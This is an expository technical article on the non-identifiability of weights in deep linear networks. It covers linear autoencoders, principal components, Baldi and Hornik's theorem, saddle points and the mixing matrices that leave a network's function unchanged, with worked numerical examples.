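# Non-identifiability of weights in deep linear networks

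## Linear networks, principal components and identifiability

A linear network is a neural network whose units only add up weighted inputs. Ordinary networks also pass each sum through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, before the next layer uses it. Each layer of a linear network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so several layers in a row are equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix. Many different sets of layers give the same single matrix, so knowing exactly what the network computes is not enough to determine its weights. Statisticians call such weights non-identifiable.

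### How the layers collapse

Consider a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. The first-layer weight matrix W₁ has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), so the first hidden unit computes x₁ + 2x₂ and the second copies x₂. The second-layer weight matrix W₂ has rows (1, 0) and (3, 1), so the first output copies the first hidden unit, x₁ + 2x₂, and the second output is 3(x₁ + 2x₂) + x₂ = 3x₁ + 7x₂.

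A single layer with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 7) would compute the same function. Its matrix is the product W = W₂W₁, with the first layer on the right because it acts on the input first. As a check, the input (1, 1) produces the hidden responses (3, 1) and then the output (3, 10), and multiplying (1, 1) by W directly also gives (3, 10). Adding more layers only adds factors to the product. Menon (2024), in *The geometry of the deep linear network*, calls the model deep learning for linear functions. With N layers of d-by-d matrices, it has Nd² adjustable numbers, but its function depends only on the d² entries of the product.

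### Why anyone studies them

Deep linear networks have little practical use because, as Wendin and Altafini (2025) point out in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, they can express only what ordinary linear regression can. Researchers study them to understand how they learn and what happens between input and output.

Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the task is to multiply a number by s, a network with one weight w has the error ½(s − w)², and w changes at the rate s − w, quickly at first and then more slowly. Adding a hidden unit, with weight a going in and weight b coming out, changes the error to ½(s − ab)². Now a changes at the rate b(s − ab), and b changes at the rate a(s − ab). If both weights start near zero, both rates are near zero, however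 large the error is. The error therefore barely changes until the weights have grown enough to speed each other up, and then it drops suddenly.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved these equations in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. When the weights start small and equal, the time needed to learn a relationship is inversely proportional to its strength s, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the network learns strong relationships first. The one-weight network closes the gap to any target at the same proportional rate, so it does not learn strong relationships sooner. Splitting one weight into two therefore changes the course of learning but not what the network can learn. They also trained a nonlinear network on the same task, a set of 32 items arranged in a tree of categories, and its learning curves rose in similar steps. They warned that the resemblance probably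 depends on the problem.

The same thing happens with whole matrices. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) notes that a two-layer linear network with a wide enough hidden layer can represent exactly the same functions as a single layer, but its training depends strongly on how the matrix is factored between the layers. According to *Compressive Sensing* (2026), part of the difficulty is that the order of matrix multiplication matters, so both the directions in the product and their strengths change during training.

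Training can create differences between hidden layers that do not appear in the product matrix. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) calculated how one step of gradient descent changes the hidden similarity matrix of a deep linear network in the limit of infinitely wide layers. This matrix contains the inner products between a layer's responses to each pair of inputs. Before the step, the matrix at every layer matches the one for the raw inputs, up to scale. After the step, each matrix contains an extra term aligned with the training targets. The size of that term at layer ℓ is proportional to ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6, which equals 1, 5 and 14 for the first three layers.

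Theorists therefore treat the linear network much as physicists treat the hydrogen atom, a comparison that Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) draw explicitly in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. The network is simple enough to solve but still nonlinear in its weights. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and urge researchers to solve models of this type first. Wendin and Altafini list as an open question whether insights about generalisation in linear networks transfer to nonlinear ones. The ambiguity in the weights does not depend on the answer, because it follows from algebra and holds exactly in the linear case.

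### Covariance and principal components

To say what a linear network has learned, we need to describe the structure in its data. The variance of a measurement is its average squared deviation from its mean. The covariance of two measurements is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise together and zero when they have no linear relation. A covariance matrix has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else.

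The running example is the eight points (±3, ±2, ±1), the corners of a box centred on the origin. Each coordinate has mean zero. The first is always 3 or −3, so its variance is 9, and the other two have variances 4 and 1. The product of the first two coordinates is 6 at half of the corners and −6 at the other half, so their covariance is zero, and the other covariances are zero for the same reason. The covariance matrix is therefore diag(9, 4, 1). Any other data set with this covariance matrix would work as well for what follows.

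The first principal component is the direction along which the data vary most. Each later one is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. In the example, the variance along a unit vector (u₁, u₂, u₃) is 9u₁² + 4u₂² + u₃². Since the three squares sum to 1, this is a weighted average of 9, 4 and 1, and it reaches 9 only when u₁² = 1. So the first principal component is the first coordinate axis, and by the same argument the second and third components are the second and third axes. Keeping only the first two coordinates preserves 13 of the 14 units of total variance.

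The components need not lie along the axes. If two measurements have the covariance matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), the data stretch out along the diagonal. Multiplying by this matrix turns (1, 1) into (9, 9), nine times the original, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Vectors that a matrix only stretches are its eigenvectors, and the stretching factors are its eigenvalues. The principal components are always the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them.

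Principal components have two small ambiguities even without a network. A component is a line through the origin, so (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) describe the same one. If two variances are equal, as in diag(4, 4), the variance is the same in every direction in the plane, so the data don't determine which directions are the components. This second ambiguity doesn't arise in the example because the variances 9, 4 and 1 are all different.

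The network for the example is a linear autoencoder, a linear network trained to reproduce its input through a narrower hidden layer. It has three inputs, two hidden units and three outputs. Its first layer W₁, the encoder, has two rows of three weights, and its second layer W₂, the decoder, has three rows of two. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that such a network finds the space spanned by the leading principal components but mixes the components arbitrarily in its weights.

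### Rank, inverses, rotations and the SVD

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1, because every output is a multiple of (1, 2). A hidden layer limits the rank of the product matrix, because whatever passes through two hidden units can vary in at most two independent ways. The product matrix of the three-two-three autoencoder therefore has rank at most 2 and cannot copy all three coordinates.

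An invertible matrix is a square matrix whose effect another matrix can undo. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) adds a vector's second coordinate to its first, and its inverse, with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), subtracts it. The rank-1 matrix above has no inverse because it sends both (2, −1) and the zero vector to zero, so no matrix can recover the original vector from the result.

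Some invertible matrices, called orthogonal, also preserve all lengths and angles. The matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) turns the plane by about 53 degrees and sends (5, 0) to (3, 4), which also has length 5. The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose, the same table with rows and columns exchanged. Reflections are also orthogonal, such as the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps the two coordinates. Here, "rotation" covers both. Adding the second coordinate to the first is invertible but is not a rotation, because it leaves (1, 0) unchanged and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), which shrinks the right angle between them to 45 degrees.

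The singular value decomposition (SVD) extends the idea of principal components to any matrix. It expresses the matrix as a sum of triples, each made up of an input direction, a strength and an output direction. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. For example, the matrix with rows (1.8, 2.4) and (−0.8, 0.6) sends the direction (0.6, 0.8) to (3, 0) and the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1). Its first triple therefore links (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0) with strength 3, and its second links (−0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1) with strength 1. For a covariance matrix, the input and output directions coincide and are the principal components. In the running example, these directions are the three axes, with strengths 9, 4 and 1.

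When a linear network learns to do something other than copy its input, the SVD of its product matrix is the natural list of what it has learned. Saxe and colleagues also apply the SVD to the training data, where each triple pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the desired outputs, and s is the strength of that pairing. We can use "learned components" for both the principal components in an autoencoder and the SVD triples in other linear networks.

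### Identifiability and the hyperbola

A statistical model assigns each value of its parameters a probability distribution over possible observations. The model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions. If two values give the same distribution, no amount of data can distinguish them, because both fit any data equally well.

Suppose someone predicts shoe size from height in centimetres and height in inches, with a coefficient for each. Raising the first coefficient by 1 and lowering the second by 2.54 changes no prediction, so the two coefficients are not identifiable, but the total effect of height is. Identifiability often fails only partially like this, so it is useful to find out which quantities remain identifiable.

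For a network, the function takes the place of the distribution. Two sets of weights are equivalent if they have the same product matrix, and a property of the weights is identifiable if all equivalent weights agree on it. The smallest network whose weights are not identifiable has one input, one hidden unit and one output. If it copies its input, then w₂w₁ = 1, so w₁ and w₂ can be 1 and 1, 2 and ½, 10 and 0.1, or −1 and −1. The solutions form a hyperbola with two branches. Lindsey and Menon (2025), in *Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network*, draw this curve as the simplest case of the general problem.

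If we know the function exactly, we know only that the weights lie on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1. Neither weight can be zero, and both must have the same sign. But the function doesn't determine the size of w₁ or its sign, so we can't tell whether the hidden unit's output is positive or negative for a positive input. An extra condition, which has to come from somewhere other than the function, can determine the weights. For example, if they must be equal and positive, only (1, 1) is left.

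With more hidden units, the hidden layer can be mixed as well as rescaled without changing the product matrix. In the earlier network, whose product matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 7), we can multiply W₁ on the left by the invertible matrix M that adds the second coordinate to the first, and multiply W₂ on the right by M⁻¹. The first layer MW₁ then has the rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), and the second layer W₂M⁻¹ has the rows (1, −1) and (3, −2). Their product is unchanged because M⁻¹ and M cancel, but the first hidden unit now computes x₁ + 3x₂ instead of x₁ + 2x₂. A matrix M used in this way is called a mixing matrix.

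Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how much the weights of a two-layer network can vary without changing its outputs. They take a random walk through these equivalent weights, and both the weights and the hidden responses drift continuously.

The learned components are still easy to find, because anyone with the product matrix can compute its SVD without looking at the separate layers. But if we already know the function exactly, what more can we learn from the weights about what the network learned? If the first hidden unit of the three-two-three autoencoder adds equal parts of the first and second coordinates, we could have discovered something about how the network represents its data, or it could be an accident of which equivalent weights training reached.

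## Baldi and Hornik's theorem: the subspace is learned, the components are mixed

Researchers encountered this question in practice before they had a theorem to answer it. Cottrell, Munro and Zipser (1987), in *Learning Internal Representation From Gray-Scale Images*, trained an autoencoder to compress a photograph. The network processed patches of 8 by 8 pixels, so it had 64 inputs and 64 outputs, with 16 hidden units between them. After training on 150,000 randomly sampled patches, it could reproduce the photograph from 1 bit per pixel instead of the original 8, with an average squared error of 0.676% of the average squared brightness.

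To find out what the 16 hidden units were doing, Cottrell and colleagues compared them with principal components, a standard tool of image compression. The variance of principal components usually falls so fast from one to the next that the first and last differ by orders of magnitude. But the hidden units all had about equal variance, and each accounted for a similar share of the output error. Cottrell and colleagues conjectured that the units span the same space as the leading principal components but are rotated within it, so that each has about the same variance.

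Each of their hidden units passed its sum through an S-shaped function, so the units were not strictly linear. After training, though, most responses stayed on the nearly straight middle part of the curve, and a linear version of the network gave compatible results. Bourlard and Kamp (1988), in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, showed that nonlinear hidden units do not help in an autoencoder of this kind, and that the best weights follow directly from an SVD of the data. A nonlinear network can match the linear solution by using tiny encoder weights to keep every hidden unit on the straight part of its curve, and large decoder weights to undo the shrinking. In their test on 60 vectors of speech data, training could not improve on the SVD weights, and training from random weights stopped at various worse solutions.

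The best solution was known, but nobody had described the rest of the error function, including the places where training might get stuck. Baldi and Hornik described it for linear networks.

### The network and its error

In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) consider a linear network with n inputs, one hidden layer of p units and n outputs, where p is at most n. Each training input x has a desired output y, and the error is the squared distance between y and the network's output W₂W₁x, summed over the training data. We use the average instead of the sum, which rescales the error but doesn't change the best weights. In the autoencoder, y is x.

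They call the decoder A, the encoder B and an arbitrary invertible p-by-p matrix C. They point out that AB = (AC)(C⁻¹B), so A and B are never unique. This is the mixing described earlier, with C in place of M⁻¹. Only the product W = AB can be unique, and their theorem is about when it is.

### The four facts

The results come as four numbered facts. They are easiest to follow for the autoencoder, where S is the covariance matrix of the data.

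In Fact 1, the decoder is fixed. The error is then a convex function of the encoder weights, so every local minimum is a global minimum. If S is invertible and the decoder has rank p, the minimum is unique and occurs at W₁ = (W₂ᵀW₂)⁻¹W₂ᵀ.

In Fact 2, the encoder is fixed instead. The error is then convex in the decoder weights, and under the matching conditions the best decoder is W₂ = SW₁ᵀ(W₁SW₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

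Fact 3 describes the critical points, where the gradient is zero and gradient descent would stop. If S is invertible, the product matrix at every critical point is an orthogonal projection P, which replaces each input with the nearest point in the space spanned by the decoder's columns. P also satisfies PS = SP.

Fact 4 adds the assumption that the eigenvalues of S are positive and all different. Two matrices of rank p then form a critical point exactly when

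W₂ = UM⁻¹ and W₁ = MUᵀ,

where the columns of U are any p of the eigenvectors of S, scaled to length 1, and M is any invertible matrix. The error at such a point is the total variance minus the variances along the chosen eigenvectors. It is lowest when U contains the p leading principal components, and every other critical point is a saddle point, from which the error rises in some directions and falls in others.

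The error doesn't depend on the matrix M. The data determine U up to the signs of its columns, but M can be any invertible matrix.

Baldi and Hornik argue that their assumptions are mild. S is not invertible only if some inputs are exact linear combinations of others, and a little noise is enough to remove that dependence or to separate two equal eigenvalues. If two eigenvalues remain equal, the geometry is the same, but U is no longer unique, for the reason we saw with diag(4, 4).

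### Why the weights must have this form

The argument for the autoencoder takes four steps. Suppose that W₁ and W₂ form a critical point and have rank p.

For any encoder, the output is a linear combination of the decoder's columns, so the best output for each input is the nearest point in the space they span. With the encoder in Fact 1, the network outputs this point, because W₂(W₂ᵀW₂)⁻¹W₂ᵀ is the projection P onto that space.

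The decoder must also be optimal for its encoder, which by Fact 2 requires W₂W₁SW₁ᵀ = SW₁ᵀ. Multiplying both sides on the right by W₂ᵀ gives PSP = SP, because W₂W₁ and its transpose both equal P. The left side is symmetric, so SP is too, which means SP = PS.

In the eigenvector basis of S, S is diagonal with entries λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The (i, j) entry of PS is Pᵢⱼλⱼ, and that of SP is λᵢPᵢⱼ. If λᵢ and λⱼ differ, these can be equal only when Pᵢⱼ = 0, so P is also diagonal. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so each diagonal entry of P equals its own square and must be 0 or 1. P therefore keeps p of the eigenvectors and maps the rest to zero.

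The columns of W₂ span the same space as the p chosen eigenvectors, but they can be mixtures of those eigenvectors. Any two bases of the same space differ by an invertible matrix, so W₂ = UM⁻¹ for some invertible M. Substituting this into the formula from Fact 1 gives W₁ = MUᵀ.

### Other targets

The result also covers linear networks trained to predict a target y other than the input x. Let L be the matrix that ordinary least-squares regression, with no rank limit, would use to predict y from x. The predictions Lx have covariance matrix LSLᵀ, whose eigenvectors replace the principal components. At a full-rank critical point, W₂ = UM⁻¹ and W₁ = MUᵀL, so the network's output is the least-squares prediction Lx projected onto the span of p of these eigenvectors.

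Suppose the data are the eight corners from before, with variances 9, 4 and 1, and the desired output is (x₁, x₂, 4x₃). The three predictions then have variances 9, 4 and 16. A network with two hidden units will keep the directions that explain the most output variance, so it will keep the first and third coordinates and drop the second, even though the second input varies more than the third. Its error is 4, the variance of the dropped output.

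The columns of U are also the output directions in the SVD of W when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Otherwise the two sets can differ, because LSLᵀ depends on how the inputs vary and the SVD of W does not.

The pattern also holds when the inputs are noisy. A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input and has to output the clean one. *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections on the Generalization of Linear* (2025) derives the critical points of the linear version. The best weights again contain an arbitrary invertible matrix, and all other critical points are saddles.

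### One minimum and many saddles

The three-two-three autoencoder can keep two of its three coordinates in three ways. Keeping the first and second gives an error of 14 − 13 = 1, keeping the first and third gives 4, and keeping the second and third gives 9. Every full-rank critical point has one of these three errors. At the other critical points, the product has lower rank, so one or both hidden units contribute nothing. Keeping only one coordinate gives errors of 5, 10 and 13, and keeping none gives 14. All of these seven product matrices except the first belong to saddle points.

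At the saddle with error 4, the network keeps the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Tilting the second direction slightly towards the omitted coordinate, to (0, ε, 1) divided by its length, changes the error to 4 − 3ε²/(1 + ε²). This is below 4 for any nonzero ε, and about 3.97 at ε = 0.1. Changing only the encoder raises the error, by Fact 1. Baldi and Hornik use this tilt in their general proof. Whenever a network with p active hidden units omits one of the p leading components, tilting one of its lesser directions towards the missing component lowers the error.

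There are two independent ways down from the saddle with error 9, because either of the kept directions can tilt towards the missing first coordinate, but only one from the saddle with error 4. Baldi's companion paper, *Linear Learning*, points out that the lower the error at a saddle, the fewer directions lead down from it. Gradient descent may therefore have more trouble late in training than early on. Baldi and Hornik thought that training was unlikely to get stuck permanently, partly because programs usually update the weights after one or a few examples, so the updates don't follow the exact gradient.

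Only one product matrix minimizes the error, but each invertible M gives a different set of weights with that product. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (2026) calculates the curvature of the error around the solution with one hidden unit and finds a direction in which it is exactly zero. Moving in that direction enlarges the encoder and shrinks the decoder to match, as on the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1.

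The absence of bad minima depends on the assumptions, including that the two layers can differ. In *Linear Learning*, Baldi proposed a faster training method that updates one layer and copies its transpose into the other. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) shows that an autoencoder with weights shared this way can get trapped if the data have zero variance in some directions.

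A case with one hidden unit shows why. Let the data vary only along the first of two axes, with variance 1, and let the encoder and decoder both use the weights (a, b). The error is (1 − a²)² + a²b², which is approximately 1 + a²(b² − 2) near a = 0. If b² is greater than 2, moving a slightly away from 0 increases the error, although a = 1 and b = 0 would reduce it to zero. The weight b, which the optimal solution does not need, creates this barrier. Separate layers remove it, because the network can change the decoder without changing the encoder.

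### A mixed solution

In the simplest solution for the three-two-three autoencoder, M is the identity matrix. The first hidden unit computes x₁ and the second computes x₂, so each unit represents one principal component.

Another solution has the matrix M⁻¹ with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Since the leading components are the first two axes, W₁ = MUᵀ has the rows (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 2, 0), and the hidden units compute

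h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = −x₁ + 2x₂.

The decoder W₂ = UM⁻¹ has rows (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Its first output is 2h₁ + h₂ = x₁, its second is h₁ + h₂ = x₂, and its third is always zero. The product matrix is diag(1, 1, 0), as in the plain solution. For example, for the corner (3, −2, 1), the hidden responses are 5 and −7, and the output is (3, −2, 0).

The hidden units of the two networks have quite different statistics. In the plain solution they have variances 9 and 4 and are uncorrelated. In the mixed one, the variance of h₁ is 9 + 4 = 13, the variance of h₂ is 9 + 16 = 25, and their covariance is −9 − 8 = −17, which gives a correlation of −17/√(13 × 25), or about −0.94. This correlation comes entirely from M, since the coordinates x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, but someone who recorded only the hidden layer might conclude that the network had found two strongly opposed features in the data.

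The two networks give the same output for every input. Baldi and Hornik note that the error on a new input depends only on its distance from the space of the leading components. For example, both networks turn (2, 5, 3) into (2, 5, 0), an error of 3. If a hidden unit added equal parts of the first two coordinates, we would therefore learn only that both coordinates lie in the space the network keeps.

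The mixing does matter to anyone who wants to study the hidden units separately. In the plain solution, removing the second unit raises the error from 1 to 5, and removing the first raises it to 10. In the mixed solution, the same removals raise it to 51 and 66. Both are far worse than removing the two units together, which gives 14, because each unit cancels a large part of the other's output.

Reed and Marks (1999) conclude in the neural network textbook *Neural Smithing* that components can't be picked from a trained autoencoder one at a time in order of importance, and that someone who wants one component fewer must train a new network from scratch. Retraining is unnecessary, since we can run an ordinary principal component analysis on the network's outputs. In the example, the outputs have the covariance matrix diag(9, 4, 0), so their first principal component is the first axis, whatever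 M is.

Separating the components requires data. The autoencoder's product matrix, diag(1, 1, 0), has two equal strengths, so its SVD determines the plane that the network keeps but no particular directions within it. The variances 9 and 4, which single out the two axes, are properties of the inputs.

### Why earlier simulations hid the connection

Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to end with a "rather 'random' looking" matrix M⁻¹. They saw this as the main reason earlier simulations had not revealed the connection to principal components. The weights of a single hidden unit would have been an arbitrary combination of all the leading components. They also used the apparent randomness of M⁻¹ to explain why the processing seemed evenly spread over the hidden units, as in the image compressor.

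Their expectation is plausible, but it isn't part of the theorem, which describes the possible weights and not which ones training will find. One reason to believe it is that mixing in the starting weights can survive training. Baldi and Hornik suggest an alternative to gradient descent that alternates between the formulas in Facts 1 and 2, computing the best encoder for the current decoder and then the best decoder for that encoder. Suppose we run this procedure twice, starting the second run with the first run's initial decoder multiplied on the right by some invertible matrix C. By the two formulas, the second run's decoder still equals the first's multiplied on the right by C after every round, even though both runs arrive at the same product matrix. The relation is less simple for gradient descent, though Reed and Marks also say that the mixing will in general depend on the random initial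 weights.

Randomness only partly explains the even spread. If every hidden unit is a random combination of all the components, no unit will be limited to the weakest ones, so the variances should be similar, but this doesn't explain why they were nearly equal in the image compressor. Cottrell and colleagues made a narrower conjecture, that the components were rotated. In our example, rotating the two hidden directions by 45 degrees gives (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, up to sign, each with variance 6.5.

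They also reported that the output weights of their network were the transpose of its input weights, which fits a rotation better than an arbitrary mixture. For a solution of the form W₂ = UM⁻¹ and W₁ = MUᵀ, this happens only if M is a rotation. The mixed solution above does not have this property. The 1989 theorem does not favour rotations, since the error is the same for every M. The preference would have to come from the training process or from something added to the error, such as a penalty on large weights. In the image compressor, the limited range of the S-shaped units may also have helped even out the variances.

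### Networks with more hidden layers

Baldi and Hornik stated without proof that the main features of their landscape also hold for linear networks with several hidden layers. In *Linear Learning*, Baldi argued for this informally by collapsing the deep network into one with a single hidden layer. He kept the narrowest hidden layer, multiplied all the matrices before it into one encoder, and multiplied all those after it into one decoder. The two networks can produce the same product matrices, so a local minimum of one should correspond to a local minimum of the other. Every local minimum of the collapsed network is global, so the same should be true of the deep one.

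Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, showed that this reasoning has a gap, because two formulas can have the same range but different minima. For example, w(w + w + w²) = 2w² + w³ can take any real value, and so can a single variable a. The first expression has a local minimum at w = 0, but a has no minimum. The example reuses one weight in several places, which an ordinary linear network does not do. It shows that the argument is incomplete, but not that its conclusion is false.

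Kawaguchi then proved the conclusion differently, using the second derivatives of the error. The theorem covers linear networks with any number of layers of any width, provided that there are no more outputs than inputs, the relevant data matrices have full rank, and the eigenvalues of LSLᵀ are distinct. Under these conditions, every local minimum is a global minimum, and every other critical point is a saddle.

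Depth makes some saddles worse. With one hidden layer, every saddle has a direction in which the error curves downwards, but with two or more, some saddles have no such direction. The simplest example is the point where all the weights are zero. For a network that has to copy a single number, the error is ½(1 − ab)² with two weights and ½(1 − abc)² with three. Both errors are 0.5 when the weights are zero. Raising every weight to 0.1 lowers the first error to about 0.490 but the second only to about 0.499, because the product of three small numbers is much smaller than the product of two.

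Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, gave a simpler proof that repairs the idea of collapsing the network into a single matrix. They show that, from any local minimum of the deep network, tiny changes to the weights can raise the product matrix to the highest rank the narrowest layer allows without changing the error. At that rank, small changes to the layers can produce any small change to the product that the rank limit permits. The product must then be a local minimum among all matrices within that rank limit, and for squared error that problem has no bad local minima. Their proof also does not assume distinct eigenvalues.

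*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) proves that all local minima are global for any convex, differentiable error function, not only squared error, if the hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input or all at least as wide as the output. An autoencoder's narrow hidden layer does not meet this condition, so our example still relies on the theorems about squared error.

The flat saddles can slow training even though they are not minima. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, trained five-layer linear networks from starting points near the two kinds of saddle. Training quickly left the saddles with downward curvature but often spent many passes through the data near the flat ones, where the error barely changed and training could easily have seemed finished. They also worked out exactly which saddles are flat.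 At every flat saddle, the product matrix is the best possible one of some lower rank. A deeper version of our autoencoder, with a narrowest layer of two units, could therefore have such plateaus at only two error values, 14 for rank 0 and 5 for rank 1.

These results all concern the error and the product matrix. Under Kawaguchi's assumptions, a deep network still has a unique best product matrix, but as Baldi remarked, there are many ways to divide it among the layers, and each hidden layer can have its own mixing matrix.

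## The full set of equivalent weights at any depth and width

In a linear network with N layers of weights, we can mix each of the N − 1 hidden layers separately. Let M₁ be the mixing matrix for the first hidden layer, M₂ the one for the second, and so on. Each weight matrix then has to undo the mixing of the layer before it and apply the mixing of the layer after it. With three layers, the new weights are

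M₁W₁, M₂W₂M₁⁻¹ and W₃M₂⁻¹.

In the product W₃M₂⁻¹M₂W₂M₁⁻¹M₁W₁, each mixing matrix cancels with its inverse, which leaves W₃W₂W₁. In a deeper network, every layer between the first and the last changes as W₂ does here.

Mixing produces infinitely many equivalent weights, but it may not produce all of them. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call a group of transformations complete if it connects every pair of equivalent weights. Whether mixing is complete depends on the widths of the layers and the rank of the product.

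### Square layers and a product of full rank

Lindsey and Menon prove that mixing connects all sets of weights with the same product if every layer is a d-by-d matrix and the product has rank d. They pick one reference set for each product and show that mixing leads from it to every other set with that product.

The reference weights come from the SVD of the product, W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the output directions, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of strengths. For three layers, the reference weights are C₁ = ΛVᵀ, C₂ = Λ and C₃ = UΛ, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the cube roots of the strengths. Their product is C₃C₂C₁ = UΛ³Vᵀ = W.

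Any other weights W₁, W₂ and W₃ with the same product must all be invertible, because a layer of lower rank would lower the rank of the product. We can then find the mixing matrices one at a time, starting from the last layer.

The last layer requires C₃M₂⁻¹ = W₃, so M₂ = W₃⁻¹C₃. The middle layer requires M₂C₂M₁⁻¹ = W₂, so M₁ = W₂⁻¹M₂C₂. The first layer's condition, M₁C₁ = W₁, then follows because both sets of weights have the same product. The choices of M₁ and M₂ give W₃W₂ = C₃C₂M₁⁻¹, so equating the products gives C₃C₂M₁⁻¹W₁ = C₃C₂C₁. Cancelling the invertible matrix C₃C₂ and multiplying by M₁ gives W₁ = M₁C₁.

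The same steps work at any depth. Each equation has exactly one solution, so every set of equivalent weights corresponds to exactly one list of N − 1 invertible matrices. To get from one set of weights to another, we can apply the inverses of the first set's matrices to return to the reference weights, then apply the second set's matrices.

In the earlier two-layer network, whose product matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 7), we can choose M = W₂. The first layer then becomes W₂W₁, which is the whole product, and the second becomes the identity matrix, which only copies its input. In a deeper network of this kind, we can choose any one layer to hold the whole product and turn all the others into the identity. The function therefore does not determine where in the network any part of the computation happens.

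In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) call a network compositionally identifiable if its overall function determines the function of each of its parts. They show that some architectures have this property under suitable conditions, but deep linear networks do not, because a product of matrices does not determine its factors.

### Counting the free directions

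Each mixing matrix has d² entries, and small changes to any of them leave it invertible. The equivalent weights therefore form a surface with (N − 1)d² dimensions. We get the same count by choosing any invertible matrices for N − 1 of the layers and solving for the remaining one.

A network with three layers of width 100 has 30,000 weights, and the product of its weight matrices has 10,000 entries. From any starting point, the weights can therefore move in 20,000 independent directions without changing the function. For N layers of equal width, the fraction of directions that are free is (N − 1)/N, which is half for two layers and nine tenths for ten. If the weights must also be balanced, Menon's formula gives 9,900 free directions instead of 20,000.

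A network with two layers of width 2 has eight weights and four free directions, which Nguyen and Montúfar write out. We can rescale the first hidden unit, rescale the second, rotate the hidden plane, or stretch it along one diagonal while shrinking it along the other. In each case, we apply the inverse change to the second layer.

Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, derive the count from how small changes to the weights change the product. If we change W₁ by a small matrix E₁ and W₂ by E₂, the product changes by approximately E₂W₁ + W₂E₁. When W₁ is invertible, E₂ alone can produce any small change in the product. So d² of the 2d² independent directions change the function, and the other d² do not. For a slight mixing M = I + εA, the weight changes are approximately E₁ = εAW₁ and E₂ = −εW₂A, so the two terms in the product's change cancel.

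The surface of equivalent weights also has separate parts, as the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1 does. Invertible matrices either preserve orientation, like a rotation, or reverse it, like a reflection, and no continuous path of invertible matrices connects the two kinds. Zhao and colleagues note that the set of equivalent weights inherits such properties from the mixing matrices when all the layers are invertible. With N − 1 mixing matrices, the set has 2ᴺ⁻¹ separate parts. A two-layer network therefore has two, which are the two branches of the hyperbola when d = 1.

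### Narrow and wide hidden layers

Most networks have layers of different widths. In the three-two-three autoencoder, the number of hidden units equals the rank of the product, and mixing those units still produces every equivalent set of weights, as Baldi and Hornik's theorem implies. The dimensions are consistent with this, since the network's 12 weights match the 8 dimensions of the set of 3-by-3 matrices of rank 2 plus the 4 of the mixing matrix.

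Suppose instead that a network copies a single number through two hidden units. Its four weights must satisfy one equation, which leaves three free directions, while a 2-by-2 mixing matrix has four entries. Mixing still reaches every solution, but different mixing matrices can now produce the same weights. For example, if the weights into and out of the second hidden unit are both zero, rescaling that unit leaves all four weights unchanged.

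Mixing stops being complete when the hidden layer is wider than the rank of the product and the network also has more inputs or outputs than that rank. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs that copies x₁ to the first output and always gives zero at the second. Its product matrix is diag(1, 0), and these are three of the ways to build it:

- W₁ = diag(1, 0) and W₂ = diag(1, 0), so the second hidden unit is always zero and the output layer ignores it.
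- W₁ = I and W₂ = diag(1, 0), so the second hidden unit copies x₂ but the output layer ignores it.
- W₁ = diag(1, 0) and W₂ = I, so the output layer reads the second hidden unit, which is always zero.

Multiplying a matrix by an invertible matrix doesn't change its rank, so no mixing matrix can turn diag(1, 0) into I, and mixing cannot turn any of these networks into another.

### Products of lower rank

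Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, describe the equivalent weights for any depth, any widths and any rank. They group the weights by the rank of each layer and of each product of consecutive layers. Only finitely many combinations of these ranks are possible, so there are finitely many groups. Mixing preserves all of the ranks, so it cannot move weights from one group to another.

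For two layers of width 2, their formulas give the following pieces.

| Rank of the product | Ranks of W₁ and W₂ | Dimensions of the piece |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 and 1, or 1 and 2 | 4 each |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 2 and 0, or 0 and 2 | 4 each |
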